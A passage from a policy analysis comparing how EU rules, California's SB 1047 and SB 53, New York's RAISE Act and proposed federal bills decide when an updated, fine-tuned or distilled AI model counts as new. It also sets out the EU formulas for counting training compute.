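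### Duties that continue without a new model

Once the duties apply, an update can create substantial work without creating a new model. The provider must keep the technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model current throughout the model's lifecycle. The European Commission (2025) repeats this commitment in the transparency chapter of its code of practice. The copyright policy must also cover later training. Each model needs a public summary of its training data, and the guidelines defer to the AI Office's template on when the provider must revise that summary.

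The compute a developer uses to update its own model also counts towards the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission tells providers whose models start below the threshold to monitor their compute for the whole lifecycle and to notify it if the total passes the threshold. The gap that exists for downstream modifiers therefore does not exist for developers. A developer that made the 31% modification to its own model would have a single model above the threshold and would have to notify the Commission.

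If a provider has persuaded the Commission that its model does not present systemic risk despite passing the threshold, an update can also reopen that decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse it.

The most demanding continuing duty is risk assessment, which providers of models with systemic risk must carry out for as long as the model exists. The guidelines call for ongoing measures, plus more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have done so. Providers that don't sign must show compliance another way and can expect more questions about how they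 have modified their models. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not requested formal technical standards for models by October 2026 and was pointing companies to the Code instead.

### When an update needs a new risk assessment

Before releasing a model, a signatory to the European Commission's Code carries out a full risk assessment and prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. The report includes the signatory's reasons for considering the remaining risks acceptable. If the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons, it must repeat the full assessment and update the report.

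Under the Code, further training can require an update if it materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. Giving the model new tools, or more computation for each answer, can have the same effect without changing its weights. A serious incident with a similar model, or a better testing method that casts doubt on the old results, can also require an update, even if the model itself hasn't changed. The Code therefore covers many changes that a threshold for training compute would miss.

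If a signatory deliberately makes a change that it intends to release, it must complete the full assessment and update the report before release. A major update therefore undergoes much the same check before release as a new model, though the signatory can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. The signatory must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it. It can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay.

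Signatories must also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. This should catch a series of small updates, each of which seemed too minor to undermine the report. Signatories can skip this report update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed, or if they will release a more capable model in less than a month. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at points they have chosen in advance, for example after a set amount of time or training compute.

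A model can partly rely on an earlier assessment if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that qualifies as a safe reference. The European Commission's Code requires the signatory to justify the comparison in the Model Report. Under the Code's glossary, such models are assumed to have materially similar capabilities, tendencies and means of acting. If the comparison holds for every systemic risk the signatory has identified, the signatory need not make the six-monthly updates or publish a summary of the report. A slightly smaller or cheaper version of an assessed model might qualify, but a version that is much better at hacking presumably would not.

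The Code still uses the concept of model versions, which the Commission dropped from the guidelines. For risk assessment in general, "model" covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. But when models are compared, "model" means a single version. A signatory therefore can't show that a version without safeguards is similarly safe merely by pointing out that it belongs to the same model as a well-protected one.

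Under the Code, whether a model needs a fresh assessment depends more on what has changed than on whether it legally counts as a new model. A developer may rely in part on the assessment of a close predecessor when assessing a newly pre-trained model, but may need to fully assess a heavily updated model before its next release.

### Is it better to treat every update as the same model?

The lifecycle rule spares developers from repeated filings. Under the April draft, a developer that improved a large model every month might have had to draw up a separate, mostly identical set of documents each time. The rule also removes any reason to keep an update just below a threshold or to split it into parts. It makes the provider's responsibility continuous, so a developer cannot rely only on the assessment it did at launch.

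These advantages depend on the continuing duties working well, but developers do not yet have to meet those duties for models released before August 2025. In the March 2026 example, the developer could double the model's training compute and release the result without an assessment under the AI Act until August 2027. This is a serious gap for older models that developers are still improving, but it is temporary and will shrink as newly pre-trained models replace them.

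A more lasting weakness is that the developer makes the first judgement about whether an update has materially undermined its own report. A compute threshold is cruder, but an outsider with the training figures can check it. Under the Code, a developer in a hurry to release an update could persuade itself that the old reasoning still holds, and the AI Office might not see the new results until the next six-monthly report. The office can ask for information sooner, and according to Mätzler, its first requests in August 2026 included additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk about their risk duties. Less is at stake for models without systemic risk, because their providers must meet documentation and copyright requirements but don't have to assess systemic risk.

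The rule also gives the pre-training run a special status that may soon be unjustified. In April 2025 the EU AI Office observed that pre-training still accounted for the vast majority of the compute behind the most advanced models. But 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 came from Cursor's later training. If developers begin to train their own models this way, they could improve one base for years without creating a new model in the Commission's sense. The continuing duties would still apply, but requirements that start with a new model, such as a minimum interval between generations, would not.

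## How did California's SB 1047 separate derivatives from new models?

About a year before the European Commission issued its guidelines, California's legislature tried to write the distinction between new and modified models into law. Its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, defined both categories. The bill passed both houses in late August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Later drafters could still work from its text, and its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, went on to write SB 53, which California enacted in 2025.

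SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol, test each model, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

### Two ways to make a covered model

The bill's duties applied to "covered models", which a developer could train from scratch or make by fine-tuning another covered model. A model trained from scratch was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the training or fine-tuning was the new model's developer. From 2027, a state agency would have updated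 the two compute thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would only have followed inflation.

The bill did not exempt companies that fine-tune their own models. A developer that used 3 × 10^25 operations to update its own covered model would have made a new covered model, whereas the Commission's lifecycle rule would treat the updated version as the same model. The bill is less clear about a developer that uses that many operations for reinforcement learning after pre-training, before releasing anything. Under a literal reading, that developer would have made two covered models.

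Below the fine-tuning threshold, a modified model was a "covered model derivative". There were four kinds:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy modified by some means other than fine-tuning, such as adding tools or removing safeguards
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations
- a copy combined with other software

All four are copies of a covered model, so the list leaves out most distillation. A student model trained from random weights on a covered model's outputs is not a copy of that model. The student would have been a covered model only if its own training had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Merging two covered models would probably have produced a derivative of both, because the bill defined fine-tuning as exposing a model to additional data, which merging does not do.

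The final text's definition of a fine-tuned derivative also required the fine-tuning to have cost more than $10 million, which looks like a drafting mistake. The June version had no such condition. Taken literally, the final definition meant that a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its safeguards would have been neither a new model nor a derivative, unless it was also combined with other software. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the $10 million in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as the minimum for becoming a developer. The drafters probably repeated the phrase in the wrong definition, and a court might have disregarded the cost condition, since the bill called for a liberal interpretation.

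### What the original developer owed

The original developer owed the same basic care for all four kinds of derivative, including copies that other people had downloaded and changed. It had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to take reasonable care to build in safeguards against that harm and to ensure that a derivative's actions could be traced back to that derivative. The developer could not release the original model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

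Other duties applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled. The developer had to protect these against theft and misuse, be able to shut them down, and report safety incidents involving them within 72 hours. These duties covered an unmodified copy on the developer's own servers, but none applied to the same copy on a stranger's computer. For copies combined with other software, the bill excluded harms to which the covered model had not materially contributed.

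A modifier who reached the fine-tuning threshold took on the duties for the resulting model. The original developer still had some responsibility, because its testing procedure had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model that was dangerous.

### The first drafts and the 25% rule

At first, SB 1047 set no amount of further training that would turn a derivative into a new model. In February 2024 Wiener introduced the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which defined every model based on another as a derivative unless it was "entirely independently trained". A company could have trained an open model further with ten times the original compute, and the result would still have been a derivative. By this definition, Composer 2 would be a derivative of Kimi K2.5, although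 Cursor did most of the training. The California Legislature kept the definition in its version of 16 April.

Under these drafts, the original developer had to prevent people from using derivatives to cause critical harm. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this the bill's biggest problem, because a company that released its weights might have been fully liable for unrelated models that others later trained on top of them. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade group, by contrast, argued that the special treatment of derivatives favoured the largest existing models, and anything built on them, over new models from upstarts. Both objections have some force, since the definition put nearly all the responsibility on whoever trained the first model rather than on those who built on it.

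The definition also had a loophole, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) pointed out in June. A developer could train a model, copy it unaltered to other hardware and claim that the copy was an exempt derivative.

In May, Wiener (2024) replied to the open-source critics in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that almost all open-source developers would have no duties under the bill. The duty to be able to shut a model down would end once the model left the developer's possession. Wiener was also considering changes to the definition of a derivative.

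Under an amendment in early June, a model was no longer a derivative if the fine-tuning had used more than 25% of the original model's training compute. Modifiers needed to know the original figure to apply this test, so developers who made fine-tuning possible had to give them enough information to do so. The amendment was close to a proposal in a post by thezvi, who argued that if a model has changed by less than that, its original developer did most of the work and should bear the consequences. The post also recommended clarifying that "fine-tuning" included further training in the style of pre-training.

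The 25% rule determined when a model stopped being a derivative, but apparently not when it became a covered model. At that stage, the bill required a covered model to have used more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a company added 3 × 10^25 operations to a model that had taken just over 10^26. This is about 30% of the original compute, so the original developer would no longer have been responsible for the result. The modifier would not have been responsible either, unless the original compute counted towards its total.

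### The fixed figure and its critics

Later in June the committee replaced the 25% rule with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, above which a model counted as a new covered model. It also extended the developer's duties to derivatives, which closed the copying loophole.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection questioned its own figure. The original developer of a model trained with about 10^26 operations would have to guarantee its safety even after fine-tuning that used nearly a third as much compute as the original training, and the committee concluded that this might not be possible. According to a leak that the committee thought roughly accurate, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI advised customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about 65 million times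 less data than GPT-4 was trained on.

The same threshold determined when the original developer's responsibility ended and the modifier's began. Setting it much lower to relieve the original developer would therefore have turned small companies and hobbyists into developers of covered models. The committee kept the figure and allowed regulators to adjust it from 2027 as evidence accumulated.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected in early August that the fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost, which was true at the time. Its other objections were weaker. It argued that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but the bill defined developers as only those who trained or fine-tuned above the thresholds. The firm also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but it used their total training compute, while the threshold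 applied to compute used to fine-tune an already covered model.

Supporters of open models were more worried about the original developer. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) argued that developers would find it difficult, if not impossible, to certify the outcomes the bill required, especially for derivatives. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what others did with them.

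Wiener (2024) had already answered some of these points in July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that a recent amendment had made clear that the shutdown duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. He also wrote that people who fine-tuned a model had duties only if they used massive amounts of compute.

The August amendments added the $10 million minimum, which no agency could change. Calvin explained that modifiers would also have to reach the full compute threshold themselves, because they might not know how much fine-tuning an open model had already received. If three companies in turn each added 2 × 10^25 operations, none of them would become the developer of a new model, although together they had used twice the threshold. Calvin expected the common law to stop companies from splitting up their training on purpose. The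 amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar "reasonable care", and made clear that an original developer was liable only if its model had materially enabled the harm.

These changes largely addressed the complaint about start-ups but only softened the one about open models. A developer that publishes its weights cannot monitor fine-tuning or refuse customers, as one that keeps them can, yet it still had to take reasonable care over what other people's copies might do. Even after the amendments, *SB 1047 is Amended* described the bill as "a kind of purgatory for open models".

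In June, thezvi had made the best defence of the bill on this point. If any fine-tuning ended the original developer's responsibility, developers of open models would effectively have none, because users can easily undo the safeguards. This is a good argument against a threshold of zero, but it does not show that a developer can anticipate what another company will do with 2.9 × 10^25 operations. The "reasonable care" standard would at least have let a court consider what the developer could have foreseen.

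### Fixed and relative thresholds as models grow

California moved from a relative threshold to a fixed one. The Commission did the opposite a year later, when it replaced the fixed thresholds in its April 2025 draft with the one-third criterion. The table shows how much compute, in operations, a modification needs to reach each threshold.

| Compute of the original | SB 1047, final text | SB 1047, early June 2024 | EU one-third criterion |
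| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just over 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 (30%) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 10^27 | 3 × 10^25 (3%) | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| 10^28 | 3 × 10^25 (0.3%) | 2.5 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^27 |

The three tests nearly agree on the smallest covered models, but they diverge quickly as models grow. Suppose a company uses 10^26 operations to fine-tune a model trained with 10^27. That is about as much compute as training a covered model from scratch takes. SB 1047 would have treated the result as a new model, but neither relative test would, because the modification used only 10% of the original compute. If the original model had taken 10^28 operations to train, the company could fine-tune it with 3 × 10^27, thirty times as much as in the first case, and still be below the EU threshold.

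A fixed threshold has the opposite weakness. For a model trained with 10^28 operations, fine-tuning with 0.3% of the original compute would have created a new covered model that needed its own safety protocol and audits, even if it behaved almost exactly like the old one. If companies fine-tune larger models with proportionally more compute, nearly every serious fine-tuning project would eventually exceed the threshold. The original developer would also stop being responsible after fine-tuning that was small compared with the original training.

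Relative thresholds work better when the original model is just below the legal limit. Suppose a company adds 5 × 10^25 operations of training to a model trained with 9 × 10^25. The added compute is 56% of the original compute, so in the EU the company would probably become the provider. SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold would not have applied, because the original was not a covered model. The modified model would have been covered only if the bill's 10^26 threshold included compute that another company had used. A modification that uses little compute to remove a model's refusals falls below all three thresholds.

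A fixed threshold is easier for modifiers to apply because they need to know only their own compute and whether the original is a covered model. The final version of SB 1047 therefore did not need the June rule on sharing the original model's compute figure.

However, the $10 million minimum meant that SB 1047's effective compute threshold could rise as computing became cheaper. In June 2024, thezvi cited a rough estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations. At that price, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $21 million, above the minimum. If computing became ten times cheaper, the same operations would cost $2.1 million, and a modifier could use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before spending $10 million. That is about 14% of the compute used to train a 10^27-operation model, but more than all the compute used to train a 10^26-operation model.

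Cheaper computing would also have left some fine-tuned models outside both definitions. At the lower price, fine-tuning with 10^26 operations would cost $7 million, too little for the result to count as a new covered model, but it would use too much compute for the result to count as a fine-tuned derivative. Regulators could have closed this gap from 2027 by raising the compute threshold, provided that courts disregarded the misplaced $10 million condition in the definition of a derivative.

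## What do newer US laws and bills say about modified and distilled models?

A year after the veto of SB 1047, California enacted a lighter law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report on the models they release and notify the state of serious incidents. SB 53 counts later training toward a model's total compute and requires a report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a model. It has no fine-tuning threshold or category for derivatives.

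### Whose compute counts under SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would become a frontier model if its developer added 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning a year later.

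Because the total can only rise, once a model has passed 10^26 operations, every later version has too, even one that the developer fine-tuned only briefly. The threshold therefore determines which models the law covers, but it cannot distinguish a new model from an update.

SB 53 is less clear about companies that build on someone else's model, because it defines the model and the developer separately. A model's total compute includes the original training run, whoever carried it out. But a "frontier developer" is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, which most naturally means that a company counts only its own compute. Suppose one company trains an open model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 5 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model, at 1.3 × 10^26 operations, but on this reading neither company is a frontier developer, so nobody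 has to report on it.

A regulator could argue for a stricter reading, because the definition of a developer refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training. The second company would then be a frontier developer because the total compute had passed 10^26. But so would a hobbyist who spent $100 fine-tuning an open frontier model, and the words about what the person "has used" would mean very little. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) also ties the threshold to the compute that the developer itself intends to use.

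On the natural reading, SB 53 sets a higher threshold for modifiers than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have made a modifier responsible after 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning on a covered model, while SB 53 requires more than three times as much. Under SB 53, Cursor's Composer 2 could be a frontier model without Cursor being a frontier developer. Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had used for Kimi K2.5, so Composer 2 is a frontier model if Kimi took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, but Cursor is a frontier developer only if Kimi took more than about 3.3 × 10^25.

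The reporting duty applies when a frontier developer releases a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model", and the wording does not require the developer to have trained that model. A large AI company that already qualifies as a frontier developer because of another model might therefore have to report after lightly retraining a rival's open model, while a start-up that did the same would not.

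The original developer has no express duty to test what other people make from its model, but it may still have to consider the risks. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include foreseeable harm to which a developer's release of a model materially contributes, and releasing a model includes making it available for others to modify. So a large developer that publishes its weights would find it hard to write a risk assessment that ignores the possibility that users will remove the safeguards.

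### When an update needs a report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report covers details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A "large" frontier developer, meaning one that, with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

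The statute defines neither "substantially modified" nor "new". "New" is hard to interpret because the compute total is cumulative, so every updated version of a frontier model also exceeds 10^26 operations. If each set of weights counted as a new frontier model, the phrase about modified versions would be redundant. Some updates must therefore need no report, but the law doesn't specify which.

Large developers must decide for themselves when their models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how it determines this. *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), from the legal blog Inside Global Tech, treats this as a duty to define the term.

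Leaving the definition to developers still constrains them, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If the framework called for a report after any 10% gain on a test of hacking ability, the developer would break the law by releasing a version with a 12% gain and no report. The developer could loosen the criterion, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The weakness is that a developer can choose a vague or generous criterion from the start. The EU's Code of Practice at least gives developers a common list of triggers for judging their updates.

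Frontier developers with lower revenue don't need a framework, so they have to interpret the phrase without any criteria. Their interpretation matters less, because they only have to provide the basic report.

It is also unclear how much testing a modified version needs. A large developer must summarise the assessments it has carried out under its framework, and the framework must cover how the developer reviews assessments when deciding whether to release a model. Neither provision clearly requires the developer to repeat the tests on the modified version, so it might argue that the earlier version's results still hold and summarise those.

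By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover "substantially modified". The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple the definitions are, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are sensible, and a standard that each developer writes for itself would be hard for outsiders to verify. The legislature would still have to act on any recommendation. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) cautions that the thresholds may not keep pace with changes in how developers train models.

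### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code. It never uses the phrase "substantially modified". The closest passage restates the Code's rule on when a developer must update a model's report, and it covers only models subject to the EU AI Act. The framework adds that OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

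A California official could not tell from this which updates OpenAI considers substantial, although SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company decides. OpenAI treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document, so the EU criteria may in practice determine when it updates both. Even then, OpenAI would have no stated criterion for a model it offered in California but not in the EU.

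OpenAI's names for its safety documents don't provide a test for when a modified model counts as new. Developers usually describe a model's abilities and safety tests in a "system card". A copy of OpenAI's safety page kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company web pages, lists a full system card for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, has only an addendum to the GPT-5.2 card, which is itself labelled an update to the GPT-5 card. GPT-5.2 came out shortly before SB 53 took effect, so these labels reflect OpenAI's habits more than its reading of the statute.

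The label makes little legal difference. SB 53 accepts a report that forms part of a larger document, such as a system card, and an addendum with the required contents should also satisfy the law. A dispute over whether a model was "substantially modified" is more likely when a developer changes it and publishes nothing.

Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, has also published a framework and says it releases detailed system cards when it launches new models. Its proposal for a federal law would have developers update those cards when models are "substantially modified", the same phrase that California left undefined.

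### New York's distillation clause

SB 53 does not mention distillation, but New York's legislature addressed it in the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), passed in 2025. The bill defined a frontier model in two ways, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The first definition covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The second covered models made by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" at a computing cost above $5 million. The second definition was still in the bill when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

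The main argument for the clause is that a student can acquire abilities that its teacher needed far more compute to develop. A threshold based on the student's own training would then miss a model with some of the same dangerous abilities. At thezvi's rough 2024 price for computing, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the clause could have covered a student trained with about a fourteenth of the compute that the ordinary threshold required.

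In practice, the Act would have covered fewer companies than this suggests, because its duties applied only to "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have produced a frontier model, but would have had no duties under the Act until its total spending on computing for such models exceeded $100 million. The Act would have most affected companies that already trained frontier models and sold smaller, cheaper versions of them.

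The clause made sense for those companies because they know which of their models they distilled and what that cost, and they already have the staff and tests to assess the distilled models. Without the clause, a company could publish a careful assessment of its largest model and none for the small version that most of its customers use.

The clause would have been much harder to apply to anyone else. Computing leaves bills and server logs, but an outsider who has only the finished model may struggle to prove whose outputs it was trained on, and a developer that distilled a rival's model without permission has good reason to hide it. The clause, as Hunton quotes it, also sets no minimum share of teacher-written data, even though developers may use a frontier model to write only a small part of their training data, and text from such models is now all over the web.

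The clause's $5 million threshold was also a poor measure of danger. It would have covered a model distilled for $6 million to summarise documents, but not a more capable model trained from scratch for $60 million. And if computing became 14 times cheaper, the clause would add almost nothing to an ordinary compute threshold, because $5 million would then buy about 10^26 operations.

New York removed its distillation clause before it could apply to anyone. On 27 March 2026, Governor Hochul signed an amendment that brought several key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment deleted the distillation clause and the $100 million cost condition for frontier models. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

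The case for matching California was mostly practical. Morrison Foerster expects the change to make it easier for large developers to comply in several states at once (*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The amendment also replaced the $100 million computing-cost test for large developers with a revenue test, which Cooley puts at $500 million a year, as in California. Uniform definitions save companies work, but they don't address the concern about in-house student models. New York could have kept the clause for developers that distil their own models, where problems of proof hardly arise.

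### What covers a distilled model now

After the amendment, the two states' laws have the same scope and cumulative compute threshold, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A student trained from random weights is therefore a frontier model only if its own training took more than 10^26 operations. The teacher's training does not appear to count towards this threshold, because the student is a separate model, not a modification of the teacher.

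The answer could change if the developer built the student from the teacher's weights. Some developers cut parts out of a large model and then train what remains on the large model's outputs. That looks like a modification of "a preceding foundation model", so the original training would count and the small model would probably be a frontier model from the start. Two students with similar abilities could have different legal positions because only one inherited weights from its teacher.

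Because "substantially modified version" is undefined, a regulator might also try to apply the phrase to a student model distilled from the developer's own teacher model, particularly if the developer sold the student under the teacher's name with "mini" added. That reading is strained, though, when the student contains none of the teacher's weights.

The teacher's risk assessment doesn't cover harm from a student below the threshold, because in AGORA's text of SB 53 a catastrophic risk has to arise from an incident involving a frontier model. If the student helped someone make a biological weapon, that would not be such an incident, even if the student had learned everything relevant from a frontier model. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to report critical safety incidents with models below the threshold. California's legislature seems to have known that the threshold might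 prove too high, because its findings acknowledge that models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that this might need further legislation.

### The federal bills

American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. Members of Congress have proposed national rules. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July, with Representative Lori Trahan among the sponsors. The bill borrows much of SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and counts operations from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with those from the original training. Its definitions do not mention distillation.

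Unlike SB 53, the bill defines a "substantial modification", as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling a new way to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a new feature. Like some of the triggers in the EU's Code, these changes need no further training.

However, the definition fits retraining poorly. If a developer doubled a model's training compute and offered the result through the same service, the model would change a great deal but its deployment would hardly change. The bill also requires a report for new models, so the developer might have to report on that basis, but it again leaves "new" undefined. The drafters probably used "substantial modification" for two different ideas, because the term also appears in the compute threshold, where it follows fine-tuning and reinforcement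 learning in the list of things to count. The definition makes little sense there, since releasing a model's weights takes no training compute.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to issue regulations with criteria for deciding whether a modification is substantial. This is the clearest improvement on SB 53, because a public official would set one standard for every developer. Large developers would still have to describe in their frameworks how they apply it.

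The Under Secretary would have less freedom over the compute threshold, which the bill allows them to raise but not lower. Yet one factor to consider is progress in algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms, like distillation, let developers get more capability from less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If small distilled models turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

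The July bill was also meant to displace closely related state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). It went to committee, where it is pending (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Trahan has since put forward a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

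Two other proposals from late 2026 would make the boundary between a model and its update matter more. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would have government evaluators inside AI companies test models before any internal or external deployment, and would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. A developer that misjudges an update under SB 53 has failed to publish a document, but under a licensing law the same mistake could mean releasing a model illegally. A licensing rule that treated every small update as a new model, however, could leave developers waiting for approval to fix a fault. Hashim and colleagues consider these two bills and the revised FRONTIER Act the serious federal proposals on frontier AI. Congress had passed none of the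 three by early December.

The table compares the two state laws and the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Unit of measurement | Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, coverage | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Operations | Not mentioned; a student trained from scratch needs 10^26 of its own |
| SB 53, transparency report | New frontier model or "substantially modified version" | None; large developers set their own criteria | Not mentioned |
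| RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distillation from a frontier model | Operations and dollars | Covered above $5 million in computing costs |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Operations | Clause removed; same position as SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act, coverage | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Operations | Not mentioned in the definitions |
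| FRONTIER Act, transparency report | New or substantially modified frontier model | Significance of the change in deployment, under federal criteria | Not mentioned in the definitions |

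## How is compute counted when models are fine-tuned, distilled or merged?

A compute threshold is easy to apply to a model trained once from scratch, but harder to apply to one that learned from another model's outputs or whose weights are an average of two other models' weights. SB 53 lists the stages of training to include but gives no method for adding up their compute. The European Commission provides a method in an annex to its guidelines, and some of its choices affect the result as much as the thresholds do.

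### Two definitions of training compute

The Commission uses "training compute" for two amounts. For a model without systemic risk, it means the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. For a model with systemic risk, or when a company is assessing whether its model has systemic risk, it means the cumulative compute, which as a general rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. A company therefore compares the narrower figure with the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models and the cumulative figure with the 10^25 FLOP threshold for high-impact capabilities.

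The cumulative definition comes from recital 111 of the AI Act, which covers activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. That phrase is hard to apply to models that developers keep training after release. Cursor, for example, trains Composer on real user interactions and ships an improved checkpoint several times a day. The Commission tells providers to monitor their compute throughout a model's lifecycle, so it evidently counts this later training. A provider that passed 10^25 FLOP only after release could argue that the recital excludes the later training, but the Commission could reply that the training came before the deployment of the checkpoint it produced.

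The one-third criterion for downstream modifiers also uses the term "training compute". If the original model has no systemic risk, the narrow definition seems to apply to both the modifier's compute and the original model's. A modifier that uses a lot of compute to generate data and little to train on it could then stay below one-third, even though data generation counts towards the 10^25 threshold.

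### The two formulas

In the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, the 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The forward pass, which processes the token, takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, takes about four more. Generating text needs only forward passes, so it takes about 2 × P × D operations.

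D is the number of training tokens, counting a token every time the model trains on it. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer trains a model with 2.6 billion parameters on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. That makes about 10 trillion training tokens and roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token, and this complicates the choice of P. Kimi K2.5, for example, uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their weights every time. Applying that definition to Kimi K2.5 would overstate its compute by a factor of about 32. The EU AI Office's April 2025 draft avoided this error by defining P as the parameters active in each forward pass. A more general formula in the final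 annex also avoids it, because it multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, and unused weights add no operations.

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak the chips achieve. In another of the Commission's examples, a language model with a billion parameters took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. With a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, the calculation is 370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

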